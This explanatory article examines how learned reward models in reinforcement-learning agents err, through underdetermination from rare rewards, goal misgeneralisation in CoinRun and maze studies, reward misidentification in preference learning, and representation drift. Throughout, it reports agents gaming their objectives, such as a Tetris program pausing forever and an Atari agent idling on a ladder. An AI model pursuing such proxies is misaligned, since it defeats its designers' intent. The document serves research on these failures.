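# Errors of learned reward models in agents that keep learning

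## What is a learned reward model, and why would an agent that keeps learning need one?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more of it. Many such agents also learn a reward model, which predicts how much reward a situation would bring. The agent uses this prediction in place of the real reward for situations it has not encountered, so the prediction can be wrong where it has never been checked. These errors are harder to manage in continual learning, where the agent keeps learning while in use and is never frozen, because both the reward model and the internal representation it takes as input keep changing.

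### The parts of the agent, and one decision

One example is Memory Maze, a benchmark used in *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte, 2026). The agent moves through a randomly generated maze, and the border of its camera image has the same colour as the target object. When the agent touches that object, it receives a reward of 1 and the target changes.

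The images are the agent's observations. An encoder network turns each image into a representation, or latent state, which is a list of numbers that keeps what matters in the image and drops much of the rest. The encoder typically learns to do this largely through unsupervised learning, which uses only the observations, without rewards or labels. One common method trains the network to rebuild the image from the latent state. A world model then predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. By applying the model repeatedly, the agent can compute where a series of actions would lead without taking any of them. Researchers call these computed futures "imagined".

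The reward function is the fixed process that issues reward. In the maze, it is game code that checks which object the agent has touched, and the agent sees its output only for places it actually visits. The reward model is the agent's learned prediction of that output, for imagined situations as well as real ones. The value function is also learned, but it predicts the total reward still to come, so a spot two steps from the right object has high value even though the reward there is zero. The planner compares imagined courses of action and picks one.

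TD-MPC2, a 2024 agent for continuous control, has all of these except the reward function, which belongs to its surroundings. *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (2025) lists its learned parts:

$$z_t = h(o_t), \quad \hat z_{t+1} = D(z_t, a_t), \quad \hat r_t = R(z_t, a_t), \quad \hat q_t = Q(z_t, a_t), \quad \hat a_t = p(z_t)$$

Here $o$ is an observation, $a$ an action, $h$ the encoder, $D$ the world model, $R$ the reward model and $Q$ the value function; $p$ is a policy that suggests actions. The planner looks $H$ steps ahead for the action sequence with the highest

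$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k R(\hat z_{t+k}, a_{t+k}) + \gamma^H Q(\hat z_{t+H}, a_{t+H}),$$

where $\gamma$, a little below 1, discounts later reward. Every term in this sum is a prediction. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026), which describes a newer agent of the same family, gives the reason: the planner has no direct access to the true expected return.

Suppose the border is red and the corridor forks (the numbers here are invented). Three imagined steps to the left bring predicted rewards of 0, 0 and 0.9 and end at a value of 4.0. Three imagined steps to the right bring no predicted reward and end at a value of 4.5. Ignoring the discount, left scores 4.9 and right scores 4.5, so the agent goes left. But the object there is orange, so the reward function gives no reward. The reward model predicted a high reward only because the object's code is close to the code for red objects.

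That gap of 0.9 is a generalisation error, meaning a difference between the reward model's prediction and the reward function's output in a situation the agent has not experienced. It is also an exploitable error, because it led the search to choose a worse option (worth 4.0 instead of 4.5, if the value function was accurate). If the reward model had predicted 0.3 for the orange object, the prediction would still have been inaccurate, but the agent would have gone right and lost nothing.

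An agent need not consult its reward model at the moment of choice for such errors to count. Agents in the Dreamer family train a policy on imagined paths beforehand. In DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, introduced, the value function learns to match

$$R^\lambda_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\big((1-\lambda)v_t + \lambda R^\lambda_{t+1}\big),$$

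where $r_t$ is the predicted reward, $v_t$ the predicted value, $c_t$ marks whether the episode continues, and $\lambda$ sets how far the target relies on the imagined path rather than on the value estimate. An error in $r_t$ therefore passes into the value function and from there into the policy. DreamerV3 has a partial corrective, a second and weaker training signal from the rewards recorded on real paths, though this covers only places the agent has visited.

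### Why the agent has to predict reward

Beren Millidge's *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) uses the errors of learned reward models to explain why animals respond to each other's pain. Millidge contrasts the brain's representation, which has many dimensions, with a reward signal that has very few, perhaps only one. No animal could live through every state that its brain can represent, so it needs a model that can predict the reward for states it has never experienced. Millidge treats this as ordinary supervised learning, in which the model learns from pairs of latent states and the rewards that came with them, then predicts the reward for other latent states. Planning especially requires such a model because it involves evaluating states that have not happened.

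Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, reaches the same conclusion in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021). The agents he describes can observe the reward function's output as they act, but they cannot query it about hypothetical situations. Byrnes also explains why such an agent benefits from having a reward model as well as a value function. If the value suddenly drops partway along an imagined path, either the value function is inconsistent or the agent has just collected a reward at that step, as happens in the maze when it touches the right object. The agent needs a separate prediction of immediate reward to tell which.

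Byrnes's *My AGI Threat Model* (2021) describes a further difficulty, which is that the reward function and the learned value function take different inputs. The reward function's input might come from a button or a camera, while the value function's inputs are concepts in the world model. A person can dislike the idea that the universe is infinite, even though no innate circuit for pain or hunger responds to that idea. Conversely, a pattern of sensation might be rewarding even though the person has no concept of it and so cannot plan to bring it about.

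Neither argument shows that every agent needs a reward model. An agent that learns only from steps it has actually taken can use the rewards it received. An agent that has the rules of a game can compute the reward of a hypothetical move, as the program AlphaZero could in chess and Go. Millidge similarly exempts AIXI, a theoretical agent that can evaluate its utility function in any state. An agent needs a reward model when it evaluates futures for which it has no such rules, and this looks like the normal case for an AI meant to do what people want. For example, nobody has code that computes whether a person will be pleased next week. Byrnes expects real reward signals of that sort, such as human feedback, to be rare and expensive.

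Strictly, a reward model predicts immediate reward and a value function predicts total reward, but Millidge and Byrnes do not use these terms in the same way. Byrnes (2024) writes in *Against empathy-by-default* that Millidge's "learnt reward model" is more or less his own "valence guess", the output of the value function. A commenter on Millidge's post had already made much the same complaint, that a predictor of immediate reward need not influence decisions. Much of the dispute between Millidge and Byrnes applies to both reward models and value functions, because both are learned scores on the same changing representation, and because in agents like Dreamer the value function learns partly from the reward model's output.

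### Which systems fit the description

The best-known predecessor is MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019). It learns to predict reward, value and policy, and uses these predictions to search before each move, simulating 800 continuations in board games and 50 in Atari games. MuZero lacks the unsupervised part, since its hidden states need only support those three predictions and don't have to describe the observation.

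DreamerV3 comes closer on that point because it learns its code largely by reconstructing its inputs. The reward loss also trains the encoder, so the code is not purely unsupervised. All its parts learn at the same time while it acts. It does not plan when choosing an action, but *Dream-MPC* (2026) adds a planner for this. So laboratory agents with the whole design do exist, for as long as their training lasts.

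*Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Newt, a successor to TD-MPC2 that trains one language-conditioned world model on hundreds of tasks and still plans by predicted return. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which obtained diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recorded play. In its last phase of training, the policy maximises the reward that a learned model predicts on imagined paths. The main network stays frozen, and no new reward arrives that could expose a mistake. The robot system in *Dream to Remember* (Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues, 2026) keeps taking on new tasks. It can practise them in imagination, using a learned success classifier to score the imagined latent states, but its world model never changes.

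The agent from Burchi and colleagues comes closest to a world-model agent that learns in use. It keeps updating its world model, reward predictor, value function and policy during each test episode, which raised one version's reward per step by 53.7% after 4,000 steps in the largest maze. But its encoder stays frozen, and every new episode starts from the original weights, so nothing it learns in one maze carries over to the next.

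Most readers will have met the term in connection with language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a network to give the preferred answer the higher score. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that answer A is preferred to answer B at $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A learning algorithm then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. The vocabulary fits awkwardly here, because the scoring network is a reward model of human judgement but is also the language model's reward function, since it supplies the reward on which the language model trains.

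After training, a chatbot normally writes its answers without a reward model. Wu (2025) surveys the exceptions in *Sailing by the Stars*. A system can generate many answers and keep the one the reward model scores highest, or use the scores to guide the text as it writes. Some training does not need a learned reward model either. In mathematics and code, developers can often check the answer directly. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that developers increasingly have a language model grade answers against a written rubric, so the reward again depends on a learned model.

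As of late 2026, agents that learn after release change this only slightly. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes agents whose weights are fixed at deployment and rarely, if ever, change afterwards. It proposes storing lessons from feedback as text instead of updating the weights. With corrections of this kind, one model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) reports that reinforcement-learning agents are also typically kept fixed after deployment, even where they continue to receive a usable reward signal, such as completed rides or accepted code suggestions.

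Researchers have begun to update weights as well. *CLaaS* (2026) presents a service that trains an agent on its own attempts in deployment. *Sleep-Time Training* (2026) updates an agent's weights from a day's interactions while the user is away, and was tested over four days of simulated services. What the agents learn persists, but *Sleep-Time Training* relies on checks of what happened in the environment rather than a learned prediction of what would happen. On this evidence, agents in everyday use do not yet plan with a learned reward model whose underlying representation keeps changing. Byrnes thinks such agents are likely, arguing that an agent that picks up a new idea in conversation must be able to keep it and learn how valuable it is. Stored text can meet part of that need without changing the weights, so the argument is weaker than it looked in 2021.

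On a theory that Millidge and Byrnes broadly share, the mammalian brain has the full design and keeps it for life. The cortex learns a world model largely without supervision, older structures beneath it issue reward, and other circuits learn to predict that reward from the state of the cortex. The part that issues reward has its own sensory input. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* gives the example of the superior colliculus, a mostly innate visual system separate from the visual cortex. But the reward may still depend partly on what the animal has learned. Byrnes suggests that when a person short of salt thinks of eating a salty cracker, the brainstem rewards the thought itself, based on both the body's need for salt and a learned forecast that the plan will bring it. The theory is a conjecture, and Millidge labels the post on empathy "pretty speculative".

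### Two kinds of failure

An agent with this design can go wrong in two ways. Its reward model or value function can differ from the reward function, as with the orange object in the maze, or the reward function can differ from what its designers wanted. Byrnes cites a program that learned to play Tetris and survived forever by pausing the game. Such a program may predict its reward accurately, but the designers' scoring rule allowed the pause. Scoring well in a way the designers did not intend is called specification gaming. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, which Byrnes revised in January 2026, calls a mismatch between the learned value function and the reward function a failure of "inner alignment", and a mismatch between the reward function and the designers' intentions a failure of "outer alignment".

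Continual learning can correct errors in the reward model's predictions, but not errors in the reward function itself. Each new reward is evidence about the reward function, so an agent that has walked to the orange object and received nothing can correct its prediction. It cannot learn from such experience that the reward function is mistaken, because it uses that function's output as the standard for learning. A more accurate reward model may even make specification gaming worse. Byrnes doubts that this distinction helps much in finding solutions, since the most promising ones, such as tools for reading an agent's concepts directly, would bear on both kinds of error. But it is hard to work out where errors come from without it. The designers of the Tetris program needed a better scoring rule, whereas the maze agent needs better predictions in places where it has received little or no reward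 data.

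## Why do rare rewards leave the reward model underdetermined?

A reward model is underdetermined when several models fit every reward the agent has received but disagree about other situations. This can happen with as few as two features.

Take a fruit-picking robot whose representation consists of two features, ripe and red, each either 0 or 1. The reward function issues 1 for anything ripe and 0 for everything else. So far the robot has picked a ripe red fruit, coded (1,1), for a reward of 1, and an unripe green fruit, coded (0,0), for a reward of 0. Its reward model is linear, so the predicted reward is

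$$\hat r = w_{\text{ripe}} \cdot \text{ripe} + w_{\text{red}} \cdot \text{red}.$$

The green fruit puts no constraint on the weights, because the formula gives 0 for it whatever they are. The red fruit requires only that the two weights sum to 1. Infinitely many models satisfy this, including these four:

| Weights (ripe, red) | Ripe red fruit | Unripe green fruit | Ripe green fruit | Red stone |
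|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (3, −2) | 1 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| *True reward* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The solution the robot reaches depends on how it learns. A common choice is the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which here is (0.5, 0.5). Gradient descent starting from zero weights reaches the same solution, because each correction is proportional to the example's features, so the example (1, 1) always raises both weights equally. The resulting model predicts 0.5 for both a ripe green fruit, which is worth 1, and a red stone, which is worth 0. More ripe red fruits would not change these predictions, but a single reading from either a ripe green fruit or a red stone would determine the weights as (1, 0).

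### The general case

Suppose the code has $d$ features and the agent has reward readings from $n$ linearly independent situations, meaning that none of their codes is a weighted sum of the others. If $n$ is smaller than $d$, there are directions $v$ in the space of weights with $\phi_i \cdot v = 0$ for every experienced code $\phi_i$. Adding such a $v$ to the weights leaves every fitted prediction as it was, but it changes the prediction for a new situation $\phi$ by $\phi \cdot v$. With 512 features and 20 independent readings, 492 directions are free. The data fix the prediction for a new situation only if its code is a weighted sum of codes the agent already has readings for. (A neural network can also fit curves, which gives it more freedom still, though there is no equally simple way to count it.)

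*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a similar condition for whole agents, "goal-environment ambiguity", in which two goals produce the same behaviour during training but different behaviour elsewhere. It proves that training in such an environment may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal.

When several reward functions fit the data equally well, the learner's inductive biases determine which one it learns, and they don't always divide the weight equally between features. If the network responds twice as strongly to red as to ripeness, training raises the internal weight for red twice as fast, and each unit of that weight has twice the effect on the predicted reward. Red therefore ends up with four times the influence. The fitted weights are 0.2 for ripeness and 0.8 for red, so the robot rates the stone well above the ripe green fruit.

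Earlier learning has a similar effect. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, derive an approximate rule for how an agent's preferences move when it trains on a new goal. In its simplest form, with every feature equally easy to learn and a target value of 1, the rule is

$$w = w_0 + \frac{1 - \phi \cdot w_0}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}\, \phi,$$

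where $w_0$ holds the weights before training. The same rule holds for a linear reward model. If the fruit robot starts with a weight of 0.4 on red from some previous job, it ends at (0.3, 0.7). Training moves the weights by the shortest route to a solution that fits, and then it stops. For an agent that keeps learning, this means that two copies with identical recent rewards can disagree about the stone because of what they learned earlier.

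### Sparse reward and rarely observed reward

"Rare reward" can mean two things. One is a sparse reward, which is almost always zero, but the agent observes the zeros. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) uses a maze of this kind, in which a simulated robot gets feedback only on reaching the goal. The usual difficulty with such tasks is working out which earlier steps led to the reward. Learning a reward model is easier, because each observed zero is also data. If the fruit robot picks up a red stone and observes a reward of 0, it learns that the weight on red is 0, so the weight on ripe must be 1. It learns more from that zero than from another reward of 1 for a ripe red fruit.

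When a reward is rarely observed, the agent gets no reading in most situations. Researchers call this setting a monitored Markov decision process. If the robot picks up the stone and nobody scores the result, picking it up does nothing to narrow down the weights. Treating the missing reading as a zero can be worse than ignoring it. Suppose the robot picks a ripe green fruit while nobody is scoring, and its software records a 0. The weight on ripe then has to be 0 and the weight on red has to be 1, the reverse of the correct weights.

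The argument that the reward model must contain errors is much stronger when reward is rarely observed than when it is sparse. With sparse reward, the agent gets a reading at every step, and if it acts on a mistaken prediction, it gets a reading that contradicts it. With rarely observed reward, such as human feedback, the number of readings depends on how often someone supplies one, while unsupervised learning keeps adding to the representation from everything the agent observes. A robot that has seen a million images and received fifty ratings may have hundreds of features whose effect on reward it has never been able to test. So more experience does not by itself reduce the underdetermination, and may increase it.

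Observed zeros have limits too, since they only help if they come from situations in which the candidate explanations disagree.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the best-known demonstration, the reward was sparse and the agents observed every zero. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts at the left and has to avoid obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10 and everything else gives 0. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. No training level had an end wall without a coin, so none of the zeros distinguished "reach the coin" from "go right".

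The failure persisted when *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the setup with 100,000 generated levels and 200 million steps, so too little training did not cause it. Varying the coin's position did help. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for agents to find them anywhere.

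These agents had no reward model, but they did have a value function, which Langosco and colleagues examined separately. Over 950 images, its output was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When they made the end wall permeable, the value function peaked just before the wall, yet the agent carried on through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. The two networks had therefore learned different things from the same ambiguous experience. The policy had learned to go right, the value function had learned to rate the wall highly, and neither had learned to target the coin.

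It is hard to predict which feature an agent will follow. In another of their experiments, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young also trained convolutional networks in mazes, but their agents usually favoured shape.

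*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin as its example of this failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) measured how many training levels have to distinguish the true goal from a proxy, a different goal that usually leads to the same behaviour. In the simplest game, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze. The share of levels with the cheese elsewhere varied from 0.001% to 10%. Standard training produced mice that went to the corner until that share reached about 10%. In a version where the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% was enough.

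These mice did receive evidence against the proxy, so strictly speaking the data no longer fit both goals. The paper's theorem explains why the failure persists. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share $\alpha$ of levels separates the goals, an agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most $\alpha$ on average. Real training stops short of the optimum, say within $\varepsilon$ of it. Whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, an agent that always pursues the proxy falls within that margin, so training can accept it. A reward model can therefore be underdetermined in practice even when the data, if fully used, would identify the right answer.

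The remedy they tested trains the agent on a pool of levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible score. In the corner game, every version of this method worked when 1% of levels were separating levels, and some versions worked with fewer. But the method assumes that the agent gets a reliable reward in those levels, which an agent that rarely observes its reward does not have.

Brown and Young studied which preferences agents acquire when training doesn't determine them. They trained 298 agents to find objects of particular colours and shapes, some on one goal and some on two in succession, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were fairly coherent, though nothing in training had required this. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Preferences from the first stage persisted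 after the second, and an existing preference for one feature of the new goal slowed learning about its other features. They ran each training sequence only once, with one architecture, but the results suggest that where training leaves preferences unconstrained, an agent may acquire consistent preferences that nobody chose rather than random ones.

### Learning the reward itself from comparisons

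In CoinRun, the agent received the true reward throughout training. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied a case closer to a learned reward model, where the learner has only comparisons between pairs of behaviours and never receives the true reward. For each of three simulated robot tasks, they generated 52,326 comparisons, fitted a reward model to them, and trained one policy on the model's output and another on the true reward.

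| Task | Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | Success when trained on learned reward | Success when trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks the reward model also scored the bad policy higher than the good one, so poor policy training does not explain the failures. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification. In the feeding task, most recorded attempts brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. In those attempts, the distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position, which becomes negative behind the mouth, rise and fall together. The reward model learned to use the signed difference, so it gave even higher scores to a spoon that moved past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Hardly any comparisons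 covered that region, and only a search for high-scoring behaviour reached it.

High held-out accuracy did not guarantee a good policy, because the held-out pairs had the same gaps as the training pairs. Some models with over 99% accuracy still produced poor policies. Removing features that did not affect the true reward, such as joint angles, drastically improved performance on the reaching task. This fits the counting argument, because fewer features leave fewer free directions.

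Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) created a problem much like the fruit robot's in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. A simulated arm should handle the larger of two cubes, which always has the same colour within each task during training. For the picking task, a reward model working from images judged 83.3% of pairs correctly when the colours matched training, but only 16.7% when the colours were swapped. The model had learned to judge by colour, which indicated the wrong cube after the swap.

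When Hwang and colleagues raised the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task in a version without images, the standard methods improved only marginally. Giving the reason for each preference ("the cube is larger") helped much more. Their method splits the encoding of each behaviour into a part that lies along the direction of the stated reason and a remainder. It then trains the reward model to predict the preference from the first part and penalises any difference in reward that comes from the remainder. For the fruit robot, a reason such as "because it is ripe" would push the weight on red towards 0, which supplies the missing equation. With reasons, accuracy on swapped colours in the picking task without images was 82.0%, against 54.0% for the basic method, and it reached 91.3% with 2,000 comparisons. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons, accuracy was still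 78.3%. However, the preferences and reasons were synthetic, and real people's reasons may be less reliable.

Reward models for chatbots have the same weakness. According to *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), they can reward features that don't affect how good an answer is, such as its length and style.

### Mistaking a means for an end

A learner can also misinterpret what its feedback measures. People who compare two short clips of behaviour naturally think about what will happen next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a chess player who cares only about winning and so prefers clips in which the opponent loses a queen. A learner that assumes each choice reflects only the reward within the clip will conclude that capturing queens is itself rewarding.

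In the simplest case, a person compares two single steps from the same state $s$, one leading to $s_1$ and the other to $s_1'$, and judges each by the reward so far plus the expected future reward $V$. The reward at $s$ is common to both and cancels, so the person chooses the first step with probability $\sigma(V(s_1) - V(s_1'))$, where $\sigma$ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model. The standard learner fits $\sigma(\hat r(s_1) - \hat r(s_1'))$ to these choices, where $\hat r$ is the learned reward. The best fit is $\hat r = V$ plus a constant, so the learner uses the value function as the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves this for unlimited data, provided that the comparisons connect all the states. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

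This would be harmless if the agent used the result only as a value function. But if the agent uses it as a reward, it receives that reward again for every step it spends in a state just short of the goal. Marklund and colleagues show how serious this problem can be in an example with three states. A common state gives reward 0. From there, the agent moves with a small probability $\varepsilon$ per step to an intermediate state with reward −1, then to a goal with a large reward $M$, and then back to the common state. The agent can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

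For illustration, let $M = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 1/100$. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the reward model predicts 1 for the intermediate state instead of −1. Under the predicted rewards, the cycle earns 21 in 102 steps, about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. An error of 2, on a scale that runs to 20, therefore makes the agent stay there, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average. The example requires that the agent cannot return to the goal often and that it can stay indefinitely in a state that is useful but unrewarding.

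Marklund and colleagues describe an agent from 2018 that played the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward model. The agent needed to use a ladder to get a key, and the model rewarded climbing, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

Marklund and Van Roy propose fitting a reward function and a value function to people's choices together. They prove that, under two assumptions about how those choices relate to long-run preferences, this recovers the right reward function even if the person is wrong about how the world works. The proof covers preferences over clips of every length, which matters because the reward cancels out of the person's choice in the single-step comparisons above. No amount of such single-step data could separate reward from value unless the learner also assumed that the person predicts the future correctly.

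### Can better features make a few rewards enough?

Even with 512 features, a handful of reward readings could be enough if unsupervised learning organises the representation so that a few features capture what matters for reward, and the learner concentrates on those. This argument is sound, though limited, and there is some evidence for it.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) provides the clearest measurements. A simulated robot arm learns a linear reward over eight features, four of them relevant, from ten demonstrations that neglect one or two of the relevant ones. The method identifies which features the demonstrations taught well and keeps their weights, resets its beliefs about the neglected features, and holds the apparently irrelevant ones near zero. A person then answers questions comparing pairs of movements. Averaged over 20 configurations, the method achieved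 13.0% higher reward than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. Holding only the irrelevant features near zero also helped, but less. Because the features were supplied by hand, the result shows the benefit of knowing which features matter but is little evidence of whether unsupervised learning would find them.

Other studies show that unlabelled experience can help. The *CoinRun* study let a different agent keep learning in levels where the coin had moved, without reward information there, and reports that it generalised correctly to the coin. Zhang trained an encoder, without using reward, to represent which states in a maze lie close together, and agents that used it did better on the sparse-reward version. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) isolates the latent variables that reflect people's preferences before fitting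 the reward model to them. None of these experiments measures how much an unsupervised representation reduces the number of reward readings needed, and the optimistic reply depends on that figure.

Good compression can also make things worse. In an orchard where every ripe fruit is red and nothing else is, a single number is enough to reconstruct both properties, so an encoder trained to produce a compact representation may well merge them. The robot then has one feature and one informative reading, which fully determine its reward model, but the model still mispredicts the reward for a red stone.

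## What happens to the reward model when the representation beneath it changes?

The fruit robot's weights were uncertain, but its two features at least stayed the same. In an agent that keeps learning, the features change too, and this alters the predicted rewards even if the reward model itself stands still. Write the prediction as weights applied to a representation, where $\phi_t(s)$ is the code that the encoder gives situation $s$ at time $t$:

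$$\hat r_t(s) = w \cdot \phi_t(s).$$

If unsupervised learning updates the encoder while the weights $w$ stay fixed, the prediction for the same situation changes by

$$\hat r_{t+1}(s) - \hat r_t(s) = w \cdot \big(\phi_{t+1}(s) - \phi_t(s)\big).$$

The situation and its true reward stay the same when the representation drifts, but the predicted reward can change. Only the component of the drift along $w$ affects the prediction, so drift at right angles to $w$ has no effect, however large it is.

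A similar limit applies to reward models that are not linear. A function $f$ is $L$-Lipschitz if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than $L$ times that distance. It follows that

$$\big| f(\phi_{t+1}(s)) - f(\phi_t(s)) \big| \le L \, \lVert \phi_{t+1}(s) - \phi_t(s) \rVert.$$

For the linear model, $L$ is the length of $w$. The bound limits how far a prediction can move, but it doesn't show whether the prediction gets better or worse.

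*Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) uses this bound to decide where a learned reward should get its inputs. Chu's system adds a learned correction to an ordinary reward model's score. The correction takes as input a language model's internal representations of the prompt and answer, which can come from the model being trained or from a frozen copy of it. Over 1,000 training steps, the variance of the correction's output was 0.087 with the changing representations and 0.002 with the frozen ones. The changing representations also produced a slightly worse chatbot, with a win rate of 87.1% instead of 90.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test judged by another language model. The size of the effect may be specific to this system, but its direction is consistent with the equation.

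Drift can also add up over many small steps. Chu cites earlier work in which the randomness of training keeps codes moving indefinitely, like a diffusing particle, so their typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps. On that pattern, four times as much training moves the codes twice as far.

### The same concepts in a new code

The simplest kind of drift is a recoding, in which the representation keeps every distinction but expresses it differently. Suppose further unsupervised learning rotates the fruit robot's two-dimensional code by 90 degrees, so that $(x, y)$ becomes $(-y, x)$. The reward model keeps the weights (0.5, 0.5) it learned by gradient descent.

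| | Old code | Old prediction | New code | New prediction | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe red fruit | (1, 1) | 1 | (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Unripe green fruit | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Ripe green fruit | (1, 0) | 0.5 | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red stone | (0, 1) | 0.5 | (−1, 0) | −0.5 | 0 |

The robot now predicts a reward of 0 for the only thing that ever earned it a reward. The new code contains exactly the same information as the old one, but the weights no longer match it. (The bound holds here. The fruit's code moved a distance of 2 and the weights have a length of about 0.71, so the prediction could have changed by up to 1.41. It changed by 1.)

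A typical unsupervised objective does little to prevent the representation's axes from rotating. If an encoder and a decoder learn together to reconstruct images, the encoder can rotate its axes and the decoder can undo the rotation without making the reconstructions worse. Training proceeds in small steps, so a sudden rotation of 90 degrees is unlikely, but many small rotations can add up to a large one.

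If the robot has stored the raw images along with their rewards, it can correct the reward model by passing the images through the new encoder and refitting the weights. Refitting from zero gives weights of (−0.5, 0.5), which again predict a reward of 1 for ripe red fruit. If the robot has stored only the old codes, refitting doesn't help, because the old weights already fit the stored code (1, 1) and its reward of 1 perfectly. The encoder now turns the same fruit into (−1, 1), for which those weights still predict 0.

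After the rotation, refitting from zero restores all the old predictions, including the mistaken 0.5 for the red stone. Other recodings can change the predictions. Suppose the encoder doubles the scale of the red axis, so that ripe red fruit becomes (1, 2). Refitting from zero gives the weights (0.2, 0.4), which fit both experienced rewards exactly, but the predicted reward is now 0.2 for a ripe green fruit and 0.8 for a red stone. The robot's preference between them has changed, although it has no new evidence about reward.

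The starting weights also matter. After the rotation, a robot that starts from its old weights rather than from zero reaches the nearest solution, (0, 1). By luck, this is the true reward function, because the second axis now carries ripeness. If the axes had turned the other way, from $(x, y)$ to $(y, -x)$, the same procedure would have led to (1, 0). The first axis would then have carried redness, so the robot would have valued red stones and ignored ripe green fruit. Refitting can therefore make the reward model agree with past rewards again, but its predictions elsewhere may depend on arbitrary details of the encoding.

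### One concept becomes two

A concept change alters the distinctions the agent draws. Suppose the robot has settled the question of colour and has one relevant feature left, "ripe", with a weight of 1. It computes this feature from the look of the skin. Then it sees many pictures of cut fruit and learns that some glossy fruit is hard inside and some dull fruit is ready to eat. The single feature becomes two, "ripe" and "looks ripe".

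Every fruit that earned a reward had both properties, so its new code is (1, 1), and every fruit that earned nothing had neither. The weights must therefore satisfy

$$w_{\text{ripe}} + w_{\text{looks}} = 1,$$

which is the same kind of equation that left ripe and red undetermined. For a glossy but unripe fruit, coded (0, 1), the predicted reward is $w_{\text{looks}}$, which could be 0, 1 or anything else. Before the split, the rewards fixed the robot's only weight, and it has not lost any reward data since then. The ambiguity appeared because the robot learned more about fruit.

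Storing the raw images solved the rotation problem but does not solve this one, because the new encoder turns every old image of a rewarded fruit into (1, 1). The stored images do help if the robot once picked a glossy unripe fruit and received 0. Nothing in the old code could explain that 0, so the reward model had to treat it as noise. Under the new code, the same image and reward imply that $w_{\text{looks}}$ is 0. A reward model can therefore learn more from old rewards when the representation is finer, provided that they include the relevant case.

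An agent could easily mistake such a case for a change in the reward rule. Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, distinguish two ways a data stream can change. In a real drift, the right answer changes for inputs the learner has already seen. In a virtual drift, new kinds of input arrive while the old answers remain correct. The robot's reward function is fixed, so the arrival of glossy unripe fruit is a virtual drift. But the old code gives this fruit the same value as a ripe one, so to the robot the same input seems to have brought a reward of 1 yesterday and 0 today. If the robot discards its old rewards as a result, it loses good data.

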